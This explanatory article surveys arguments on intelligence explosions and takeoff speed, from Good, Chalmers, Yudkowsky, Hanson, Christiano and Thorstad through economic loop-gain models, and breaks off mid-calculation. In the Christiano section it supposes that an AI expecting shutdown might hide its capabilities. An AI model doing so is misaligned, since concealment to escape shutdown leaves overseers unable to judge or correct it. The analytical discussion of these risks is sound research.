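# Intelligence Explosion and Takeoff Speed: How Error, Noise and Drift Affect AI That Improves AI

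## What an intelligence explosion is, and what hard and soft takeoff mean

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI improving AI. The term goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones. Good argued that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which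 fairly describes the AI systems companies build today.

One AI system builds a second that is somewhat better at intellectual work, including AI research. The second uses its extra ability to build a third, and the process repeats. Suppose a coding model finds a way to train models with half the computation. Its developer can then train a better successor on the same chips, and that successor, a better programmer, looks for another saving. Whether progress speeds up or dwindles depends on whether it finds one as large, and how soon.

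Using AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same work better, is usually called recursive self-improvement, whether or not humans take part. The term covers both a system that rewrites its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of the loop, applies it even where humans still do almost all the work, and even where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of AI use inside the company that makes the Claude models, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by Ord's definition but has not yet happened by Anthropic's.

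### How developers make a frontier model, and where AI can help

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights. In pretraining, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other material through the network, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly whenever the network's prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

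In post-training, a model learns partly by imitating good examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code runs. Reinforcement learning needs a verifier, meaning a person, program or model that accepts or rejects what another model produces.

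Much of the training material now comes from other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. A related technique, distillation, trains a "student" model directly on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which is an efficient way to pass on an existing ability. One model's output therefore enters the next model's training even when no AI system has done anything like research.

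Developers build software around the finished model so that it can search the web, run programs, keep notes and work through many steps. A model with this software is called an agent. Developers compare versions using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is, because real work is messier than the test.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training runs that produce released models. The other 90% went to experiments. Many of these are meant to improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given level of capability with less computation. By one simple measure in the paper, the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI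 model from 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

AI can help at nearly every point in this process. Ord's examples include a 2016 project that used AI to find better training algorithms for neural networks, and one from 2022 that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a network's arithmetic. AI now helps with more of the work. Anthropic divides model building into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean). As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. It also matched or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else had specified.

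People were still much better than AI at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. How much this matters is an open question. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so automating this work speeds up research even if the AI never acquires good judgement. But promising ideas still have to be tested in experiments, which need chips and time however quickly an agent writes the code.

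### Feedback, automation, acceleration and explosion

None of this shows that an explosion is coming. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, complain that writers on the subject conflate several different claims, and offer definitions to distinguish them.

The weakest claim is that a *feedback loop* exists, meaning that a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Arguably most technologies have one. Engineers use computers to design computers, and AI development has long had such loops.

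*Full automation of AI research* becomes possible when AI alone can make improvements at least equal to those human researchers make at the same cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this "automatability" because a company could reach that point and still employ people, either because it is slow to adopt the technology or because regulators require it to.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. It occurs when the loop gain is above 1. Loop gain is how strongly an improvement feeds back into further improvement, relative to how much harder further progress has become. The condition about outside inputs matters in practice because those inputs have been growing fast. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff numbers at frontier companies doubled or tripled each year from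 2023 to 2025, and the total supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If capabilities accelerate under those conditions, the cause may be the added money and hardware.

An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense, is growth in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If capability doubles every year, it grows exponentially and eventually very fast, but it is still finite at every date. If instead the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to complete that series. Some limit would slow the growth first, much as a population that grows exponentially runs short of food. The equation would then no longer describe the system, but capability could increase enormously before that happened. Most people who speak of an intelligence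 explosion mean this large but finite increase.

Full automation of AI research and accelerating progress can each happen without the other. Progress could slow down even after AI took over all of AI research, if each new idea was harder to find than the last. Good overlooks this possibility when he writes "unquestionably", and Cunningham and colleagues quote his sentence as an example of treating full automation as enough for acceleration. Progress could also accelerate while people still did some of the research, as long as their number did not have to grow.

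A real acceleration can also stop early. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, AI agents may improve it very quickly, but they can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" like this because AI will probably help with some parts of model-building much more than with others.

A definition of an intelligence explosion also needs to specify what is growing. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow tasks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and AI might improve quickly at them while its broader usefulness grew at an ordinary pace. Ord has a similar worry about recent economic models, many of which include AI's efficiency but not its intelligence. In such a model, a company runs more and more AI workers on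 the same chips, but no worker is more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, because developers could also make the systems more intelligent.

### Hard and soft takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A hard takeoff lasts from minutes to months, and people usually imagine it as abrupt and confined to one project. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, and people usually imagine it as continuous and spread over many actors. "Fast" and "slow" are common synonyms for "hard" and "soft", and "FOOM" is a nickname for a hard takeoff. Each label combines how long takeoff lasts, how abrupt it is and how many actors it involves, and people who disagree about takeoff have often had different parts of this definition in mind.

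How long a takeoff lasts depends on when you start measuring. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to strongly superhuman AI, and calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes to days and "slow" if it takes decades to centuries. Others start much earlier, for instance when AI first adds five percentage points a year to American economic growth. If AI transformed the economy over ten years and then far surpassed human ability in one month, the takeoff would be soft when measured from the start of the economic change but hard when measured from human-level AI.

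The shape of a takeoff describes whether capability climbs step by step or jumps. A jump is a gain so far above the earlier trend that many years of progress at the old rate arrive at once. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a jump in this sense, because no earlier aeroplane could make the crossing and the first one that could was far faster than any ship. A takeoff without such jumps is called "continuous", but not in the mathematical sense. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that even a hard takeoff can be drawn as a continuous curve.

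Location concerns who has the advanced AI during takeoff. In a local takeoff, one project uses its gains to speed up its own research and pulls ahead of everyone else. Alternatively, many companies and countries advance together, buying and copying from one another. This was the main question in a long debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a sudden and local takeoff, while Hanson expected a gradual and widely shared one. Both thought that change would eventually be very fast.

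A continuous takeoff can still be over quickly. An imaginary index of research ability might start at 1 when AI reaches human level, with the first doubling taking two months and each later doubling taking 20% less time than the last. The index would pass 1,000 after ten doublings, in just under nine months. It would never jump, and several rival companies could go through the same sequence at the same time. This takeoff would be hard in duration but soft in shape and location. It might still look abrupt to an outsider who tested the systems only every three months, since the index could rise 64-fold between the last two tests. In the opposite case, a single discovery would lift AI well above human level overnight, and the rest of the takeoff would then take twenty years.

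"Slow" can also mislead about dates. If AI starts to help with AI research early and gradually, the early gains make later ones happen sooner, and very capable AI may arrive earlier than if the help came all at once near the end. A soft takeoff also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, considers an explosion very likely. A hard takeoff could in principle happen without an intelligence explosion, if human researchers found an improvement large enough to cause the takeoff by itself.

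### Error, noise and drift

The loop described so far assumes that each improvement is real and reaches the next system intact, but errors, noise and drift can make that assumption false. Errors are mistakes in the work, such as a bug in the training code or a wrong conclusion from an experiment. Noise is random error that averages out over repeated measurements, as when two identical training runs end with slightly different benchmark scores and the higher score is mistaken for progress. Drift is a change that builds up over generations because nothing corrects it. For example, a model that grades answers a little too generously helps train a successor that grades a little more generously.

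## The classic argument and the objections to each premise

Good went from ultraintelligent machines to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. In full, his argument has four premises:

1. Designing AI systems is an intellectual task.
2. A more capable system does that task better.
3. Each gain in capability leads to a further gain, and the gains do not shrink too fast from one system to the next.
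4. Nothing outside the loop stops it.

If all four premises are true, a system slightly better than its makers at designing AI begins a long series of increasingly capable systems. The premises don't determine how fast this happens, so a person can accept all four and still expect a soft takeoff.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form. He distinguishes human-level AI from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and from AI++, which is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build human-level AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ soon after that. By "before long" he means within centuries and by "soon after" within decades, so his conclusion is compatible with a very soft takeoff. Each step is also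 conditional on the absence of "defeaters", which are things that keep intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban.

Chalmers's step from human-level AI to AI+ relies on what he calls extendible methods, meaning easily improved ways of making intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer, as developers have done since 2010. Sexual reproduction is not, because improving how people have sex does not make their children more intelligent.

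The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument. Chalmers calls its crucial assumption the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose a system is 10% more intelligent than its designer. If the thesis is true, it can design a system 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same in turn, and intelligence rises a hundredfold in just under fifty generations. The loop gain in this case is 1. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the loop gain is one half. Every system is still better than the last, but intelligence never gets more than about 21% above where it started.

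The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for enough generations to get far beyond human ability. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. Chalmers restates it for any capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming skill. Let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. If people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, and G′ rises at least in proportion to G from then on, then G explodes. Another ability H, such as solving scientific problems, explodes along with it only if large enough increases in G reliably bring increases in H. Cunningham and colleagues point to the same gap between G and H when they separate narrow from broad capabilities, and Chalmers considers its size an open question.

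### Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff

Chalmers argues that an explosion is plausible. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that it would probably be fast. His central question is how much more intelligent a system becomes when it reinvests its intelligence in obtaining more chips, faster chips or better algorithms.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised it to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from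 the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If all the neutrons had come out at once, the same k would have doubled the count every tenth of a second.

If you put improvements to AI in place of neutrons, k is the loop gain. Yudkowsky calls the result an intelligence fizzle when k is well below 1. Each further gain then requires exponentially more computation, and millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only a little more than one. When k is barely above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that has been growing roughly exponentially for decades. His hard takeoff needs a k far above 1 and improvements that take effect quickly, so he emphasises gains that require no new chip factories, such as rewriting code or renting computers. A 0.1% return reinvested every hour multiplies the original stake more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than an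 investment that returns a hundredfold once a year.

Yudkowsky expects k to be so large because an AI system could use its gains to improve the machinery it thinks with. People gained from farming, science and computers, but they could not use those gains to get bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for thinking. He also sees plenty of room for improvement above the human level, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they write programs with brains that evolved largely for outwitting other people.

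Much of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. If the returns on improving brains had diminished steeply, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. Brain size is further evidence. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if evolution had found a more efficient way to think when further thinking was worth little, brains should have shrunk, because a smaller one could do the same work for less food. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better mental "software" had made extra brain tissue more valuable. Natural selection produced these changes without foresight and without becoming better at improving brains. If the minds doing the improving also got better at it with every step, Yudkowsky would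 expect progress to accelerate sharply.

Yudkowsky admits that one can infer very little from brain sizes about how large the returns are. He also takes seriously the objection that humans made a one-time gain. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but humans also have language, writing and a much larger population. The ability to accumulate knowledge across brains and centuries may be a threshold that a species crosses only once, in which case the gap between humans and chimpanzees does not show what still greater intelligence would bring. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed that threshold. They cannot copy a complete skill from one brain to another or make a thousand Einsteins, whereas AI systems could do both. The printing press also seems to have brought larger returns than writing did, which would be odd if nearly all the benefit came at the start.

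Christiano discounts the chimpanzee comparison for a different reason, in an exchange recounted in the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it may have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at both. AI companies constantly look for such changes because customers pay for useful systems. Yudkowsky grants that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when developers aim directly at generality. Given that concession, human evolution is still good evidence that minds far more capable than a chimpanzee's don't need exponentially more hardware, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will make the same gain quickly.

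### Premise 1: designing AI is an intellectual task

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, attacked this premise in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that a mind is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with no writing and few mental challenges. No individual could design AI alone, because the work takes a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and accumulated mathematics. Chollet concluded that a superhuman machine could not do it alone either, but would contribute to the next machine as people do. In an interview clip, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he objects that believers in an explosion rely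 on an implicit definition of intelligence.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. But most of those possible problems come from worlds with no order, and in an orderly world some methods are far more general than others. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule for coins that may be biased, which puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. This rule can learn the bias of any coin, whereas a rule that always predicts heads with 73% confidence is right only for a coin with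 that bias. A person is more general still, and will notice when a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, which Laplace's rule cannot do.

Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience of its environment but sees no reason to think that it needs a lot. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and became far better than any human player after three days of playing against itself. This is limited evidence about AI research, because Go has exact rules and a perfect verifier: every finished game has a winner. Researchers have to wait for an experiment to judge a new way of training AI. Yudkowsky allows for this delay in the MIRI reply, where he supposes that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress only fiftyfold, because their experiments would not run any faster.

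Chollet has a point about the environment, but for AI research that environment is largely a data centre. The speed of the loop is therefore limited by how many experiments each improvement takes and how long they last, though his objection doesn't show that the loop is impossible.

### Premise 2: a more capable system does it better

The philosopher Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that intelligence differs from the ability to design intelligent machines. Thorstad notes that many contemporaries of the computing pioneer Alan Turing were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such machines. Chalmers's version of the argument, which uses a general capacity G, avoids this problem because G can be skill at AI design. But an explosion in G may then occur without comparable growth in other abilities.

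Hanson raised an objection about scale in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky on takeoff, later republished as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He expected AI to transform the world as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions had done, through many inventions by many people, each of which made others possible. In Yudkowsky's summary, which he noted Hanson had not confirmed, no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and human-level AI would not change that. An AI system could be better than any human researcher and still be a small part of an economy of billions of people, and it would gain far more from everyone else's discoveries than from its own. Even so, in Hanson's model of an economy that runs on machine intelligence, world output takes between a month and a year to double.

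Yudkowsky replies that people combine their efforts badly because they can exchange thoughts only through speech and writing, which are slow. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves through an online forum, led by four chess masters. A system whose parts shared their thoughts directly might likewise outdo a far larger number of human researchers. Yudkowsky also objects that Hanson's growth model includes no minds smarter than humans. Hanson answers that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean considering it negligible.

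A chess game is a poor stand-in for research, though. The thousands of players had to agree on one move at a time, while researchers can try many ideas at once and keep whatever works. Hanson's objection is mainly a reason to doubt that takeoff would be local, and it is compatible with an intelligence explosion. If every company uses AI to improve AI and they all learn from one another, the loop gain of the whole industry can be above 1 even when no single company could sustain the process.

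### Premise 3: the gains do not shrink too fast

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed the forecast that a singularity would arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises his argument that the necessary software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or the creation of an equivalent from scratch. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and his co-author Mark Greaves described the obstacle as a "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated.

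This has not slowed AI much so far. Developers have built very capable systems without understanding how a brain works, or even how the networks themselves work in any detail. But Allen's idea also applies to AI that improves AI. If each generation is more complicated than the last, the next improvement takes more understanding, and the systems' ability has to grow faster than the difficulty does.

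Thorstad makes the same argument for research in general. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers will face it too. Even a small decline in productivity adds up over many cycles of self-improvement.

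Falling research productivity does not rule out an intelligence explosion, however, because more research effort can offset it. In Thorstad's own example, computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because the industry kept increasing its research effort. In an intelligence explosion, the improved AI systems, rather than people, would supply the extra effort. Whether they could supply enough depends on the loop gain, which economists have tried to estimate from records like these.

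Thorstad is more convincing when he argues that Chalmers gives little evidence for proportionality. Chalmers says that Turing had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also questions whether Turing's advantage was small, and whether the systems Turing designed could design anything. The example therefore can't show that better designers produce successors that are even better at design.

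He also argues that performance has grown more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains on the usual measures. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had noted that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an explosion works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. Test scores alone cannot resolve this. A better measure is what the system contributes to AI research, because that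 determines whether the next gain will be larger or smaller.

Even if proportionality is true today, the argument requires it to remain true. Thorstad compares the case with world population, which for much of the twentieth century seemed to grow exponentially or even faster. A 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed. Thorstad thinks a claim of sustained growth over several orders of magnitude starts out improbable and needs correspondingly strong evidence, which he does not find in Chalmers or in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

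This is a reasonable standard for the claim he is attacking, but less growth would also matter. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to recent criticism from academic philosophers, calls the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable. But it considers it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the capabilities of AI models in ways that affect safety. Two or three quick doublings followed by a stall would fit both Thorstad's argument and this one.

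### Premise 4: nothing outside the loop stops it

A process with many steps can go only as fast as its slowest steps allow. If you speed up the parts of a computation that take nine-tenths of its running time and leave the rest alone, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. Thorstad thinks slow steps will limit AI development in the same way. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, and it is hard to believe that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient at once. Physics also limits hardware, since the best chips already have transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom.

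Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents work around obstacles. Fermi's pile had no way to remove the neutron-absorbing rod that his team inserted, but a company that runs short of one material looks for another. Yudkowsky accepts that physical limits exist but denies that they are reassuring. His example in the MIRI reply is a supernova, whose heat is finite but still far more than a fireproof suit can withstand.

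Both could be right, since workarounds exist but take time. A chip shortage could slow a takeoff by years without lowering the level that AI eventually reached. Yudkowsky's fast scenario avoids this delay because the early gains come from better software running on existing chips. Thorstad doubts that software can still improve that much, given how long people have been improving algorithms. Yudkowsky and Thorstad therefore disagree about how far AI could improve before it needed new chip factories.

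The loop may also stop because someone decides to stop it, which Chalmers regards as the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. People might refuse to build the next system, or AI+ systems might work out that creating successors was not in their interests. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point about government prevention, they agreed that the United States would not try it, because a foreign power might then build such systems first. Chalmers adds that a single AI+ system that greatly valued building better successors could restart the process, though AI+ systems built earlier might prevent this.

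### Christiano's objection to a sudden takeoff

In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Christiano expects "runaway growth" from AI that develops better AI, and disputes only that it will begin abruptly. He argues that a little before anyone can build an impressive technology, someone can probably build a slightly worse version that is already useful. So AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up AI development.

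Christiano turns this into a prediction about the world economy, which currently doubles about every 25 years. If AI transforms the economy, he expects output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky objects that feedback loops do not behave so smoothly. A chain reaction with a k of 0.999 dies out, while one with a k of 1.001 grows without limit, although the two piles of bricks are almost identical. He is right about where the two reactions end up, but they diverge slowly. After a hundred generations, the first is at about 90% of its starting strength and the second at about 111%. The second needs nearly 700 generations to double. A gradual rise in the loop gain through 1 would therefore look abrupt only if each generation was very short, or if the loop gain quickly went well beyond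 1.

Yudkowsky thinks the period of mediocre self-improvement could be very short. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time on the scale of evolution. He suggests the equivalent in AI development might be a month.

The Astral Codex Ten post sides mostly with Christiano. It treats AI research as work shared between humans and AI. As AI improves, each discovery takes fewer hours of human work, and the step from a few seconds of human work to none makes little difference. The post grants that Yudkowsky could deny that there will ever be an AI that can do two-thirds of the work but not all of it. Anthropic's figures for May 2026 count against that denial, since Claude was writing most of the company's code while people were still much better at choosing which problems to work on. But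 the figures don't show how long this intermediate stage will last. The final step also may not be small, because if every experiment has to wait for one slow human decision, automating that decision could speed up all of them at once.

Economic figures may also give little warning of a takeoff. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep many useful systems off the market, so the economy could look ordinary while AI in the laboratory became extremely capable. An AI system that expected people to shut it down might hide what it could do. In either case, the takeoff could surprise nearly everyone even if the underlying progress were smooth.

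### Which disputes measurement could settle

A company can partly test proportionality by comparing how much more research its AI systems accomplish after an improvement with how much more research the next improvement takes. It can also record how much of a project's time is spent waiting for chips, experiments or human decisions, which bears on Chollet's and Thorstad's objections. Assessing Hanson's objection requires measuring how much of a leading company's progress comes from its own AI systems and how much from ideas and tools that its rivals also have.

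Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much warning people will get, which could be measured as the time between AI speeding up research by a tenth and AI doubling its speed. Christiano's test of economic output is also measurable, but the result might come too late to be useful. The two had trouble finding an earlier test because both expected steady growth for some time and disagreed about whether it would then suddenly become much faster. They eventually bet on when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is only loosely connected to takeoff.

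Other disagreements will probably remain even with any such data. Nobody can rerun human evolution to separate the value of larger brains from that of language, or prove that AI is more like the Industrial Revolution than the first atomic bomb. Nor can anyone establish from measurements of today's systems that proportionality will still hold for systems a thousand times more capable.

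## How strong the feedback must be to sustain acceleration

Two opposing effects determine whether the loop gain exceeds 1. Better AI does more of the research, but each discovery leaves harder ones to find. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of this balance for research in general, and most recent work on the intelligence explosion adapts it.

### The standard model

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. In Jones's model,

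growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

where δ is a constant that reflects how productive one researcher is.

The exponent λ describes how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's results and have to coordinate. With a λ of 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by only about 52%.

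The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles. Growth therefore fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Jones suggested that population growth had supplied the additional researchers.

Suppose AI systems can do everything a human researcher does, and their developer has a fixed stock of chips. As Ord sets out, L then equals computing power multiplied by A, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. The growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7%, and progress accelerates. With a β of 0.8, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%, even though the number of AI researchers keeps increasing.

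Acceleration therefore requires λ/β to be above 1. In this simple version of the loop, λ/β is the loop gain.

Many papers on the subject call their key quantity "r", but they don't all define it the same way. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use it for λα/β, where α is below 1 because research needs experiments as well as labour, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can be run. The threshold is 1 for all of these quantities, but their values are not comparable. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1. If α is 0.5, Davidson and Houlden's r is 0.6, and growth slows down.

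### Estimates from past software progress

λ and β can't be observed directly, but their ratio can be calculated from past growth rates. When A grows at a steady rate, rising effort must exactly offset rising difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency has doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of effort, λ/β is 1.4.

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used estimates of this kind to argue that AI could plausibly sustain an acceleration through better software alone. Davidson and Houlden extended the argument that August. They started with an estimate for the efficiency of training computer vision models from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and adjusted it step by step.

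| Step | Median r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer move to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns decline by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around this median of 1.2, and about a 60% chance that r is above 1. The adjustments are large compared with the median's distance from 1. Without the doubling for more capable models, the estimate would fall below 1 before the last step. That doubling rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, which pointed to factors of about 1.7 and 2.5. So the evidence suggests that self-sustaining acceleration is possible but can't establish that it is likely.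 Ho and Whitfill (2025) reach a similar view in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give a substantial probability to values above 1, but they rely on weak data and doubtful models.

An r of 1.2 would also bring only a gentle acceleration. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the fast progress in their forecast comes from the initial jump in speed, when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their model, the 30 copies multiply the speed of software progress by 2.8 and the faster thinking multiplies it by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers implied factors between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden choose a more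 cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy gains.

Because of this jump, progress could be very fast for a while even with r below 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months and that these gains account for half of all AI progress. If software suddenly improved eight times as fast and r was 0.8, each doubling would take about 5% longer than the last. Leaving aside any ultimate limit on software, the first year would still contain about 19 doublings, equal to nearly two and a half years of AI progress at the earlier rate.

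Across their range of assumptions, they find about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They assume that nobody pauses the work to check for safety and that the stock of chips stays fixed. The second assumption makes the estimates conservative.

If chips improve too, several feedback loops can reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where progress in one field of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the absolute rate of software improvement by 0.7%, and the corresponding figure for hardware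 is 0.6%. Both are below the 1% needed for even exponential growth. But if a 1% improvement in either also raises the rate of improvement in the other by 0.4%, the two together accelerate.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. This held even with bottlenecks, as long as AI took over new tasks fast enough. A little automation outside software could therefore matter a lot, though the timing depends on a simple model. Building chip factories takes much longer than changing code, so an acceleration that needs the hardware loop would probably start more slowly.

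### A calibration for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop gain from more recent data, including the period when AI agents began to do substantial research. They multiply three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

The first elasticity is the return to research, which is again λ/β. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff and chips used in research, so the paper sets this elasticity to 1.

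Another elasticity is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on one scale from their benchmark results. A model gains about 4.5 points when its training computation doubles, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. In their units, this elasticity is 6.5.

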